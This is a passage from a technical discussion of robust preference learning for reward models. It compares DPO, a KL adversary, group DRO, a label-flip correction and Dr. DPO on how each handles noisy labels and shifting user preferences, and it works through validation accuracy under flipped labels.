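$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If the flips are random and the estimate is right, on average this equals the loss on the correct labels. It doesn't require identifying which labels are wrong.

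A preference version of the ten data points shows how much these methods differ. Ten people compare the same two answers, and eight choose the first and two the second. The model can assign any probability to the first answer being preferred.

| Method | Probability of preferring the first answer |
|---|---|
| DPO | 80% |
| KL adversary with a price of 1 | 67% |
| Group DRO, with the two sides as groups | 50% |
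| Correction for 10 per cent flipped labels | 87.5% |
| Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 2$ | 94% |
| Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$ | Approaches 100% |

Dr. DPO moves in the right direction if the two dissenters clicked the wrong button, because everyone then prefers the first answer. But if they belong to a group that will make up half of future users, group DRO gives the right result, while Dr. DPO gives their preferences almost no weight.

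Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas propose two checks for a method that claims to handle both outliers and shift. It should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift, and to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers. The KL method fails the first check because at radius zero it is DPO, which treats every label as correct. Dr. DPO fails the second because it gives less weight to unusual preferences even when every label is correct.

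The experiments mostly test the two faults separately. They either flip training labels at random while the users' preferences stay the same, or change the preferences through a new mixture of criteria while the training labels stay correct. Success on one test is therefore weak evidence of success on the other. Both faults affect the reward model described by Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues at once. A test for that case would include flipped training labels together with changed preferences, each fault alone, and neither fault.

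The two faults also differ in what one can tune on. If a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the validation labels is wrong, a model with true accuracy $A$ has an expected measured accuracy of

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)A$$

With 20 per cent of labels flipped, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 74 per cent, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 68. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the better model still scores higher, so a developer with enough noisy validation data can choose between them. But validation data from the old users, however much there is, can't show which model will be better after preferences change. The comparison also fails when annotators share a misunderstanding, because the same mistakes then appear in training and validation, and the model that has learned them scores higher.
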